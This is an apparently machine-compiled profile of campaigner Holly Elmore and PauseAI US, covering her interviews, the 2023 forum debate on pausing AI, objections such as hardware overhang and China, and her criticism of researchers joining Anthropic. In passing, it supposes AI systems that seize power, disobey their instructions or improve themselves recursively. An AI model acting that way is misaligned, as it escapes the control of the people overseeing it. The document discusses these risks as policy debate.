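# Holly Elmore's interviews, debates and press coverage on pausing AI

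## Holly Elmore and the record of appearances since 2023

Holly Elmore is an American campaigner who wants governments to stop companies from training AI systems more capable than today's. She founded and runs PauseAI US, a grassroots organisation that seeks an international treaty to stop such training. Before 2023 she was an evolutionary biologist and then researched wild animal welfare. Since then she has made her case on podcasts and public radio, in written debates and in at least one public talk.

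### From evolutionary biology to the pause

Elmore finished her doctorate at Harvard in 2020. She came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. As an undergraduate she had organised for New Atheism, but she recalled on the podcast *Pigeon Hour* that she disliked that many people there mainly wanted permission to upset others (rough transcript on Ivy.fm, *Podcast appearances and mentions of robin hansen*). In her first year at Harvard she found an effective altruism group with the positive purpose she had missed in New Atheism. According to PauseAI US (2024), she organised for effective altruism at Harvard from 2014 to 2020.

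She then joined Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in the same movement, to study wild animal welfare, including whether people can improve how life feels to animals in nature. She had doubts from the start about imposing human values on other species, and described her role there as "being a huge downer". She was proudest of a series on reducing rodenticide use. After three years she had tentatively concluded that larger interventions would have to wait for some transformative technology, and that people would have to deal with that technology's other problems first.

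By then she had followed the AI safety community for about a decade, but had worked in it only during one fellowship. The community is a loose group of researchers, funders and writers, many from effective altruism and the rationalist movement, who have long worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most hoped for a technical answer they called alignment, which meant building AI that does not come into conflict with people. In the *Doom Debates* podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore told Shapira, the host, that she had once asked why nobody took the danger to the public. People replied that it sounded too weird and would make the community look bad.

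In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others had signed it by the time WXXI News ran *Should there be a pause in the development of artificial intelligence?* (2023). The introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a later count of 30,000 signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

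Elmore has explained her turn to organising in two ways. In WXXI News' *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), she started with ChatGPT, which showed her that a computer could suddenly talk naturally. As she understood it, OpenAI had got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by adding compute (the computing power used to train or run a model) to the same process, and she saw no reason why more compute would not keep working. In October 2023, much closer to the events, she said that "nothing intellectual changed". She had been moved by the letter, by an article in *Time* in which the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for political action, and by a run of polls in which the public favoured a pause. The accounts are compatible, and she gave Shapira both. But the 2023 account better explains why she became an organiser, because she already accepted the danger and the polls persuaded her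 that the old excuse for avoiding the public no longer held.

Elmore raised the idea at work and saw that Rethink Priorities would not pursue it. She looked for a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area where she could volunteer, found none, and quit her job to organise on her own. Unlike many colleagues in AI safety, she had no ties to AI companies that public criticism could damage, and she thought she was more prepared for conflict than most effective altruists.

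### What PauseAI US asks for

In September 2023 a list of debaters still described Elmore only as an "AI pause advocate", with no organisation. By early 2024 she was incorporating PauseAI US, as she said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. Her profile on the funder's site, Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, explains that after the letter she saw something she could take on that nobody was trying.

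Elmore uses "pause" to mean a worldwide halt, with no end date fixed in advance, to training AI systems more capable than the present ones. Existing systems would stay in use. The letter called for a much shorter pause of six months, and she has often had to correct people who confuse the two. Her proposal applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), the example was models that cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train. She would have work resume only once there is representative oversight of the technology and a way to develop it safely. She allows that there may never be a safe way to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

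She models the treaty on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She most often proposes hardware control, which means limiting or tracking advanced chips and data centres so that nobody can carry out a very large training run. But she told the institute's podcast that other policies would be acceptable if they stopped the advance in capabilities.

PauseAI US calls for a pause on AI, but it told prospective donors in November 2024 that most of its benefit would probably come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public and politicians regard as acceptable, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. It had two programmes, protests and lobbying, and a staff of three. Felix De Simone, who ran the lobbying, had spoken to 16 congressional offices and planned to reach more than 50 others within six months. Supporters did not have to share Elmore's fear of extinction.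 Artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists could all back the pause.

PauseAI US's salaries came to $260,000 a year, and it had only enough money to last until the end of 2024 after the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety, gave it nothing in the fund's main round. In a later appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore projected a yearly budget of $440,000. By March 2026 she counted 35 local groups, and the organization had shifted its emphasis from demonstrating outside AI companies to arranging meetings between voters and their representatives. She moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026.

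PauseAI US is separate from the international organisation PauseAI, also called PauseAI Global, which has its own leadership, website and Discord server. The two share a basic proposal but raise money separately. One donor who gave $90,000 to PauseAI US in 2024 planned to give a similar amount to PauseAI Global. Interviewers tend not to distinguish clearly between them. Evan Dawson, the host of the WXXI programme, introduced Elmore as executive director of "PauseAI" before correcting himself, and spoke of its branches in Europe. The episode notes to London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?* list protests in London, Berlin and São Paulo directly after naming her as head of the American body. Elmore did not always make the distinction either, and in February 2024 she spoke as a representative of PauseAI.

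### Formats and audiences

In 2023 Elmore spoke almost entirely to people who already knew the subject. On 12 September she appeared on *The Filan Cabinet*, where Daniel Filan interviews guests to clarify how they understand a topic. Five weeks later, on *Pigeon Hour*, she asked how much she could assume listeners knew about effective altruism. The host, Aaron Bergman, said she could assume a lot and described his audience as "a pretty hardcore dozen people".

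The two real debates in the record also took place that autumn, both in writing. In the first, West's *Debate series* (2023) brought together Elmore and researchers from groups such as Epoch AI, AI Impacts and Redwood Research, all writing as individuals, to argue over whether to push for a pause. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* dates her contribution, which argued for taking AI safety to the public, to 20 September. The second followed a protest at Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, the forum user jacobjacob paired her with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in the hope that they would disagree about protesting.

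Her appearances since then have all been interviews, except for a talk she gave in Berkeley on 9 December 2025. Her 2026 appearance on *Doom Debates* was also an interview, despite the show's name. Shapira introduced it as a conversation between "two mostly like-minded people".

Elmore's audiences widened slowly in 2024. *The Inside View* was an open Twitter Space where listeners could ask questions. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse hosted her on a podcast about AI safety and philosophy, in the episode *#6 Holly Elmore on pausing AI, protesting, warning shots & more*. In October she appeared on *For Humanity*, hosted by the former journalist John Sherman. He promises "no tech background required" in the programme descriptions on MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*.

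Robert Wright, a journalist and author whose *NonZero* podcast has a following outside AI, became her most regular host. They discussed the basic reasons for worry in *The case for alarm about artificial intelligence* (2025) and the heads of the AI companies in *The Motives of the AI Moguls* (2025). They spent much of *Is Anthropic Misanthropic?* (2026) on her public criticism of people at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Her latest dated appearance, also with Wright, is *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe* (2026). It was recorded on 30 July and opens with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" from prominent people in AI.

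Elmore probably reached her widest audience on *Connections*, a show on WXXI, the public broadcaster in Rochester, New York. PBS dates her hour on the show to 31 March 2026, exactly three years after *Connections* discussed the open letter with three other guests. She had to explain things that listeners in 2023 would have known, such as distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. A listener named Tim wrote in to compare her to the horse and buggy industry in the age of the automobile.

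| Date | Programme and host | Format | Audience | Main subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2023 | *The Filan Cabinet*, Daniel Filan | Interview | AI safety insiders | Costs and form of a pause | Notes by Filan |
| Sept 2023 | Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West | Written debate | Effective altruists | Whether to push for a pause | Posts on the EA Forum |
| Autumn 2023 | Dialogue with Rob Miles | Written debate | AI safety insiders | Protests | Text edited by jacobjacob |
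| 17 Oct 2023 | *Pigeon Hour*, Aaron Bergman | Interview | Effective altruists | Her career; public advocacy | Rough transcript on Ivy.fm |
| Early 2024 | *The Inside View*, Michaël Trazzi | Interview with listeners' questions | Followers of AI on Twitter | Timing of a pause; protests | Transcript by The Inside View |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker | Interview | People interested in AI risk | Objections to a pause | Automatic transcript |
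| Undated | *Consistently Candid*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse | Interview | People interested in AI safety | Protests; warning shots | Notes by Hastings-Woodhouse |
| 8 Oct 2024 | *For Humanity*, episode 48, John Sherman | Interview | General | The AI safety community | Notes |
| 29 Apr 2025 | *NonZero*, Robert Wright | Interview | General, interested in politics | Why AI should cause alarm | Notes by Wright |
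| 11 Sept 2025 | *NonZero*, Robert Wright | Interview | As above | Motives of AI company heads | Notes by Wright |
| Autumn 2025 | *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira | Interview | People worried about AI | Rationalists' response to Yudkowsky's book | Notes |
| After autumn 2025 | *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira | Interview | As above | Her break with former allies | Notes by Shapira |
| 5 Dec 2025 | *London Futurists*, David Wood and Calum Chace | Interview | Futurists | PauseAI US and its prospects | Notes by London Futurists |
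| 9 Dec 2025 | Berkeley | Talk | Live audience | — | — |
| 26 Dec 2025 | *Foom* | Written interview | Readers on AI | Her criticism of the industry | Published text |
| 18 Feb 2026 | *NonZero*, Robert Wright | Interview | General, interested in politics | Anthropic | Notes by Wright |
| 31 Mar 2026 | *Connections*, Evan Dawson | Radio and television interview | General | Why and how to pause AI | Transcript from WXXI News |
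| Mid-2026 | *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira | Interview | People worried about AI | People who join AI companies | Transcript by Shapira |
| 30 July 2026 | *NonZero*, Robert Wright | Interview | General, interested in politics | Growing support for slowing AI | Notes by Wright |

The dates for *NonZero* are recording dates. WXXI News put *Connections* on its site on 30 March, a day before the PBS date. The date for *London Futurists* comes from the *London Futurists podcast* page in the directory Podurama. The mid-2026 *Doom Debates* episode is undated, but in it Shapira looks back with "nine months of hindsight" on the September 2025 launch of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

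Elmore has added general audiences without giving up her earlier one, perhaps because she is still quarrelling with it. A few months after *Connections*, she spoke with Shapira again for nearly two hours, much of it about the conduct of particular people whom few listeners in Rochester would have recognised.

Most of her hosts liked her or her cause. Shapira is a member of PauseAI US, though he objected when she speculated about other people's motives. In Shapira's *I'm watching AI take everyone's job*, Wright called her "a great feature on the show". Hastings-Woodhouse had the pause symbol in her Twitter name, and Sherman urged listeners to support PauseAI in the notes to another episode. The interviewer for Foom's *The moral critic of the AI industry* found her views clarifying. Dawson told her on air that he was becoming "kind of a fellow traveler".

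Sympathetic interviewers still asked Elmore hard questions. Bergman said that polls on AI policy struck him as almost meaningless, since Americans will tell a pollster nearly anything. Docker pressed her on hardware overhang, the worry that computing power could build up unused during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Dawson played a clip of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that nobody could stop "the A.I. bus", and read out an attack on pause advocates by Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Neither man was there to answer her reply. Outside the written debates of 2023, she seems to have heard opposing arguments mainly from hosts rather than from opponents themselves.

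The transcripts also vary in quality. In the one for *Connections*, she predicts a rise in "anti-ICE sentiment", where she plainly meant anti-AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek appears as "deep sea". The *NonZero* conversations include some of her most detailed criticism of Anthropic, but their public notes give only chapter titles, and Wright reserves the last part of each recording for paying subscribers.

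## The argument for a pause and the objections put to it

Elmore argues that AI companies are making their systems more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control them. She expects more compute to keep producing stronger models, and she said on WXXI News that companies can also use AI to build the next AI, which could make progress exponential. Nobody has an equally dependable way to improve control, so she thinks companies have to stop developing frontier models until control catches up.

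Many people who share these worries ask for regulation instead of a pause. Elmore supports regulation too, and PauseAI US asked its New York members to phone Governor Kathy Hochul in favour of the RAISE Act, a state AI bill. But a law against one kind of harm, such as harmful conversations between chatbots and minors, does not cover whatever else a stronger model can do next year. Legislatures also move slowly by design, so she wants the pause first to give lawmakers time to write the detailed rules.

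Elmore's case for a pause does not depend on the risk of extinction. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that when she began campaigning, she put her P(doom), the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster, at 20 to 40 percent. She usually doesn't bring up extinction with strangers. She told The Inside View that she talks to them about how intelligence gave humans their position in nature and how companies are now building it into something nobody controls. She expects harm by default because there are many more ways to damage a working system than to improve it.

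Gus Docker, the institute's host, objected that most technologies have done more good than harm. Elmore largely agreed, but described a sawtooth pattern in which the harm comes first and people then adapt, as they did to spam. She said no technology except weapons has yet threatened human existence. Her argument therefore depends on AI doing damage faster than people can adapt.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, disagrees with Elmore on this point in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She also thinks that compute drives capability, but that each further gain takes much more compute than the last. She expects gradual progress, with time to test and correct each model before the next. Her reasoning is weaker if AI starts doing much of the research, since compute would no longer be the only thing growing. Wright and Elmore have returned to this subject several times. They discussed whether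 the acceleration was itself accelerating in April 2025, whether progress had slowed in Wright's September 2025 episode, and whether recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is the wrong red line in Wright's July 2026 episode.

Elmore also points to harm that AI has already done. On WXXI News she put ChatGPT's "body count" at 18, combining suicides the chatbot had allegedly encouraged with crimes it had allegedly assisted. She also said that an American organization, whose name she had forgotten, had confirmed 90,000 job losses from AI in the past year. She named no source for either number.

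### Chips, a treaty and the standard for restarting

Elmore favours hardware control because frontier models need enormous numbers of chips that very few companies can make. She said that at almost every step of the supply chain only one company can do the work, that TSMC of Taiwan makes 90 percent of the chips, and that Nvidia controls most of those that AI companies buy. She considered the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction a form of hardware control and a useful stopgap.

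On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Elmore gave the example of another route to a pause, a law making companies pay every contributor to their training data, which might make large models unaffordable. She would welcome that effect but would not campaign for the law, because doing so would hide her real reason for wanting to stop, which is the danger of AI.

She described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an arrangement in which the nuclear powers stop other states from acquiring weapons and share the civilian benefits of the technology. She suspected that AI would need stricter controls because it is harder to monitor. An agency might have to inspect data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Another possibility was a single international centre for dangerous research, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. She had mixed feelings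 about a monopoly because she thought even a lone developer would have plenty of reason to rush.

On WXXI News she stated her two conditions for restarting more precisely: scientific consensus that the next step is safe, and democratic agreement to the changes and risks it would bring. She recalled that when people feared a CERN experiment might create a black hole, the laboratory got the estimated probability down to about 10⁻²⁶. She would like that level of certainty about AI. But physicists could start from theories they had tested for decades. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained model will do, so applying the CERN standard literally would probably make the pause permanent.

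Yaroslav, a listener to The Inside View, asked whether enough spending on safety research could make a pause unnecessary. Elmore refused to name a sum or a number of researchers, because the problem might have no solution. She could imagine changing her mind if a breakthrough let people tell what a model would do from its weights (the numbers set during training), without running it.

The two conditions, scientific consensus and consent, can also conflict. In 2024 Elmore said she would feel very differently if humanity explored ways to make AI safe and then voted to take the risk anyway. She would probably still oppose it, but she would no longer object that a few companies were deciding for everyone. In 2026 she asked for both conditions, without saying which should prevail if voters wanted to go ahead and scientists did not.

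### What "pause" meant in the 2023 forum debate

In the Effective Altruism Forum debate of September 2023, participants published separate essays and readers commented underneath. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of the debate, that most participants "posted their manifesto and went home". The main exception was the long argument under Belrose's essay.

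Besides public campaigning, Elmore's essay defended the word "pause". She thought "align AI" and "regulate AI" could mean too many things, whereas "pause AI" was short and hard to misread. It also put the burden on companies to prove their products safe. The debate did not bear her out on the wording, at least among specialists. Alexander found that participants could not agree on what a pause was, and he sorted their views into five positions:

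| Position | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months or some other fixed period |
| Surgical pause | Leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows |
| Regulatory pause | Development stops until a regulator can monitor frontier models |
| Total stop | Development stops for as long as governments can enforce it |
| No pause | Development continues at its present rate |

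Nobody defended the simple pause, although many participants had signed the open letter calling for one. Alexander thought people with quite different aims had signed it as a compromise.

Alexander placed Elmore's essay near the total stop. She told The Inside View that she had asked him to put her there, given his categories, but that she still preferred the word "pause". In an email to Alexander, she complained that he had relied too much on opponents for his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory pause. Campaigners wanted a long pause that would give alignment research time to succeed and governments time to write rules, and that would at least keep people alive if alignment proved impossible.

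Elmore rejects the surgical pause. She compared it to planning to brake just before a cliff in the dark, and said that anyone who knew where the edge was would already have solved much of the problem. She added that stopping that late would leave no margin for cheating. Michaël Trazzi, the programme's host, replied that timing matters for campaigners too, since a push for a pause in 2019 would have achieved much less than one after ChatGPT. Elmore answered that nobody can pick the right moment in advance, and that campaigners should start now because winning government support takes so long. Alexander himself conceded most of her objection, that developers might not know when danger was close.

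Other essays criticised the longer pauses she prefers. Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary ban could become permanent, as the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests had. The ban might then collapse suddenly or require ever harsher international pressure. Quintin Pope worried more about AI concentrating power in governments or companies, and opposed rules that would favour a few supposedly safer developers. Elmore does not consider a permanent ban a failure if AI never becomes safe, so her main concern with Barnett's warning is enforcement.

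Alexander had a different reason to fear a very long pause. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought it more likely than not that a world without AI would end in catastrophe or steep decline within a century. Yaroslav raised a similar point on The Inside View, asking whether climate change or war might kill everyone even without AI. Elmore replied that neither was likely to cause extinction and that rushing out a "buggy AGI" would be far more dangerous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Her answer is a good one for a pause of some years, since Alexander expected the other dangers to take generations, but it is weaker for a pause of a century, which she told Docker humanity had time for.

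David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, said afterwards that many opponents had been attacking something its supporters did not want. He also came to think that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, and that people opposed a pause if they expected alignment to work and wanted one if they did not.

### Inevitability and the precedents

When a WXXI listener compared her to the horse and buggy industry, Elmore replied that people may always innovate but don't have to innovate in this direction, and that something that could kill everyone is not progress. She has called the underlying mistake the "technology bucket error", which means putting everything from medicines to computer viruses in one category and expecting it all to turn out well. She also compared AI to radium, which people wanted to be near and even to eat. The comparison suggests that a product's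 appeal doesn't prove its worth, though she used it mainly to explain why staff find it hard to leave AI companies.

Another listener, Bob, asked whether any law had ever come before the harm it was meant to prevent. Elmore named human cloning. Countries could pursue it but have largely left it alone under a moratorium, which she said they had reached through diplomacy. She also cited nuclear treaties, though she accepted that those followed two bombings.

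The precedents show that governments can hold back a technology that works, but not that they would hold back one as profitable as AI. Cloning a person offers no country a large economic or military advantage, whereas Belrose expects advanced AI to offer more of both than any earlier invention. Nuclear weapons are the closer comparison, and forum users disagreed about them. Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built them anyway, while Manheim thought more would have done so without treaties. Elmore told The Inside View that she did not know which historical case fitted AI. She noticed that people often fear both that nobody can stop AI and that, once stopped, it might never start again.

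### China

Elmore's newest answer to the claim that China would win is that Chinese companies depend on American ones. She said on WXXI News that about five American companies carry out the huge training runs on their own, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek use distillation. She compared the Chinese companies to a water-skier, who needs the boat to go fast and can never overtake it. She reasons that DeepSeek would have less to copy if Anthropic shut down, so she considers it an excuse when Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggests that stopping would change nothing.

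At the end of 2026, the best Chinese open models are still some months behind the strongest American ones. That gap fits the comparison of China to a water-skier towed by an American boat, but it would also fit a rival that does much of its own research with fewer chips. A company that distils a model still needs its own engineers, data and compute, and it would keep them if the Americans stopped. An American halt would probably slow Chinese companies, but it would not stop them.

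In 2026 she described China as willing to build frontier models but dependent. In 2024 she had argued almost the reverse, telling Docker that China could probably build them if its government wanted to, but that it might not want to because a chatbot can say things the Communist Party forbids. She also noted that China had raised the possibility of a pause at the United Nations. Neither argument helps her if China turns out to be both able and willing to build frontier models.

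One of Elmore's arguments does not depend on what China can do. She argues that if a neighbour is building a bomb that might go off by accident, it makes no sense to build one too. Even if China went on to destroy the world, an American pause would have bought everyone some time. This holds if whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Docker put the opposite case to her, in which an American company builds it safely and so prevents a more dangerous Chinese version. Elmore replied that justifications like this had created the present situation, which may be true but does not show that the justification is wrong.

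A treaty avoids much of the problem, because Elmore would not call it global unless China agreed. Alexander likewise thought that Chinese reluctance was no reason to avoid negotiations, since the United States could decline to sign until enough other countries did. But Elmore also wants the United States to pause first if necessary. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the forum debate, saw a danger that the United States might then notice China catching up and end the pause early, when a great deal of unused compute had built up.

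### Cheating

Elmore responds to the worry that someone would train a model in secret by saying that large data centres and their heat are visible from space. On WXXI News she described a picture of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in which a football field looks like a dot. She says a criminal might still try, but governments enforce plenty of laws that people want to break, and a treaty would include verification.

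Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing. Elmore's pause would leave existing systems in use, so many large sites would keep running legally, and inspectors would have to tell whether a site was running an existing model for users or training a new one. Tracking chips and inspecting sites are therefore much more important to her plan than satellite images.

Belrose expected cheats to rent computers in countries outside the agreement, and the researchers who cared least about safety to move to companies there. Developers who obeyed the law would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Enforcement would get harder as chips became cheaper and smaller. Alexander thought people might eventually be able to train advanced AI on a laptop, although a ban could still delay advanced AI by decades.

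Belrose also objected to a pause that worked, because she feared that a global body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Alexander called such fears silly, since global treaties usually fail by being weak. A listener to The Inside View objected more mildly that a pause relies on centralised power. Elmore agreed, and said that she would not endorse anyone but a democratic government stopping AI. Her plan still needs non-democratic governments to cooperate, so voters' consent could cover only part of it.

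### Safety research without new models

Many safety researchers say they need the most advanced models to test their methods. Elmore admits she is no expert, but she distrusts a theory of safety that also produces very valuable products. She told Docker that nobody clears a minefield by stepping forward to see what happens. Researchers do not yet understand even small models, so they could start with those, or look for designs that are safer from the beginning. If both approaches failed, an international body could build the next model purely for research.

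Belrose replies that alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study before 2020, and she thinks their theories mostly led nowhere. In her account, progress came when they could work on real language models, for example by using people's ratings of answers to train models to behave better. Docker raised the poor record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading centre of the early theoretical work. Elmore answered that the institute had been a small, isolated group, and that the same research might go better with proper funding and academic support.

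When Belrose wrote, a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked said GPT-4 already gave them more than enough to do. A pause now would leave them with far stronger systems, so Belrose's objection has lost some of its force, but it still applies to problems that may appear only in a model nobody has built yet. Trazzi asked what would happen if 50 years of research without larger models still produced no answer. Elmore said people should then consider never building such AI. Her reply is consistent with her case but will not persuade anyone who thinks research on larger models would have produced the answer.

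### Hardware overhang

An overhang is dangerous because one large jump would replace gradual progress. Suppose the largest training run before a pause uses 10²⁶ operations, and the compute available for one run grows fourfold a year. After a two-year pause, a company could use 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, sixteen times as many. Without the pause, it would have reached the same size in smaller steps that let researchers find problems along the way.

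If governments also freeze chip production and available compute stays level, the hardware jump disappears, but better algorithms could still produce a jump. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result each year, the same chips can do four times as much after two years.

| During the two-year pause | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, algorithms do not improve | 16× | 1× | 16× |
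| Compute and algorithms both stand still | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Compute stands still, algorithms improve | 1× | 4× | 4× |
| Compute grows and algorithms improve | 16× | 4× | 64× |

Elmore's main reply is that chip production would not continue as before. She told Docker that data centres buy most of the advanced chips and that there are "only so many Pixar movies" to absorb the rest. She also recalled that the research group AI Impacts had looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any.

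Belrose's figures partly support Elmore. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which gives a sixteenfold gain in ten years but only about 1.7-fold in two. Most of the sixteenfold jump in the illustration would therefore have to come from buying more chips, and Elmore expects that part to disappear. But companies also need chips to run the systems that her pause leaves in use. If that business keeps growing, they will have more chips to use for training when the pause ends. A ban on large training runs would not prevent this, but her proposed limits on chip production could.

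Algorithms are harder to limit. Elmore called their improvement "the most serious technical objection to a pause" and said that any law would need some way to monitor it. In her forum essay, she accepted that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, though she did not expect it to. As a remedy, she mentioned raising the legal limit on training compute in small scheduled steps. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage such an orderly exit, and thought that even a gradual one would release compute faster than it would have arrived without a pause.

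Elmore argued in early 2024 that all this was a reason to start early, while the best models were still some distance from dangerous ones. Companies have since trained several stronger generations of models, so the safety margin she wanted has shrunk, though nobody can measure by how much.

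## The dispute with AI safety researchers who join or defend the companies

Elmore also argues that people who fear AI should not work for the companies building it, or make excuses for friends who do. She directs this argument mostly at the AI safety community she came from. In October 2024, on episode 48 of *For Humanity*, she and John Sherman asked why the movement had stayed small even though polls showed that most people opposed superintelligence. According to the programme notes, they blamed the movement's origins.

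Elmore told Shapira in 2026 that the early community preferred a technical solution partly because its members enjoyed technical work. She said they thought of themselves as futurists and couldn't stand being called Luddites. She believes some who now own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company wins.

She also blames Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. When she suggested that it look into a pause, it gave reasons against it that made no sense to her, although it had paid for brief studies of much odder causes. She noticed that it spent heavily on technical safety research and that most of the researchers went on to AI companies. Its first chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Elmore suspects that Coefficient Giving is in effect still recruiting for Anthropic. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that AI companies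 have many of the best jobs for people with that training.

Her first *Doom Debates* conversation with Shapira, in autumn 2025, was about a "circular firing squad" of people who agreed about the danger but would not support one another. Their main example was the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities, and Elmore helped with four more abroad. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, she found members more enthusiastic about criticisms of the book than about the book. The LessWrong team replied that the site exists to bring out new ideas and that its readers already knew Yudkowsky's. That policy is reasonable for a discussion forum, and Shapira accepted that the site was theirs to run. The book still became a bestseller, and Elmore believes it strongly influenced Bernie Sanders. But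 she saw the episode as a betrayal and said it led her to leave both effective altruism and the rationalist movement.

### How she thinks companies change their staff

Elmore said on WXXI News that when OpenAI started, people in these circles debated whether to join its safety team, and she thought, "why not?" She came to object to working inside the companies as they grew.

In Elmore's account, researchers join a company to make it safer. They work so much that their colleagues become their closest friends. Those colleagues tell them that outsiders don't know the whole story, and that the company can't slow down because of the race. The researchers also become rich and get to work on the most exciting technology in the world. If they make trouble, they risk losing the insider status they joined to get. She compared them to people who try to be spies without training, and said that even the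 CIA's trained spies sometimes defect.

Elmore said that people at Anthropic often talk about "being in the room", each expecting to be present when the company makes a momentous decision and to be the one who refuses. She doubts that anyone who never objects earlier will object then. She would also rather prevent a situation in which a few people in a room could kill everyone.

WXXI host Evan Dawson told Elmore he would rather have idealists in these companies than people like the investor Peter Thiel. He played a clip in which Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure. "The idealists are very manipulable," Elmore replied. She had expected her acquaintances at the companies to blow the whistle or threaten to quit, but by 2023 nearly all of them had found a reason to stay, such as the idea that OpenAI needed to keep its lead so that it would not have to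 race.

Her reply explains why good intentions may not be enough, but Dawson had asked whether the companies would be worse without idealists. To answer that, she would have to show that idealists make the companies stronger. She has suggested that well-liked recruits may do this by reassuring everyone else who works there.

Her evidence is mostly what she saw happen to people she knew, and some insiders have acted differently. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two members of OpenAI's board, voted in 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Their case also partly supports Elmore, because Altman was back within days and they lost their seats. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon also broke with his company, resigning from Anthropic and accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as McKay (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for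 Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and wrote at length about how AI might seize power. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought the work could matter a great deal as models became more capable than people, and that his background suited him to it. After years of writing about frontier AI companies from outside, he also wanted to see how one worked.

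Carlsmith conceded much to the other side. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought that Anthropic itself might cause the disaster. He knew of no company with an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he could describe was to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in time. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies to continue. He also gave an argument against his own job, which was that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from models that disobey their instructions, however good those instructions are.

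Elmore replied "Sellout" on Twitter and called the post "grade A cope". She later told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to go and then gone, and that she couldn't stand seeing people congratulate him for it. She thought he joined because Anthropic was the most exciting place he could work, and that Anthropic had wanted him partly to raise morale, because staff who admired him would feel better about being there.

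Elmore and Carlsmith largely agree about the danger. Elmore now puts her P(doom) at 50 to 60 percent, higher than when she began campaigning, and Carlsmith also supports a global halt in principle. They disagree about what to do while there isn't one. Carlsmith thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. Elmore calls this "the Anthropic defense", by analogy with the Nuremberg defence of following orders. She objects that people who use it can imagine whatever alternative they need to justify themselves.

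Carlsmith felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, but he noted that the comparison depends on what its staff would be doing instead. Anthropic may well be an improvement if they would all be at OpenAI, but it may not be if many would be working on a treaty. One reader suggested that Carlsmith himself could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith responded to the general point by saying that a pause only buys time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that companies can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger. But he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when it would badly hurt the business, which is when Elmore expects insiders to fail.

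"Sellout" also implies that money or status decided the matter, which Elmore could only guess. Carlsmith planned to make sure he could still afford to leave, and admitted that owning shares might distort his judgment anyway. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked a better question, because it challenged his decision without claiming to know his motives. The reader asked why he would take equity at all when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

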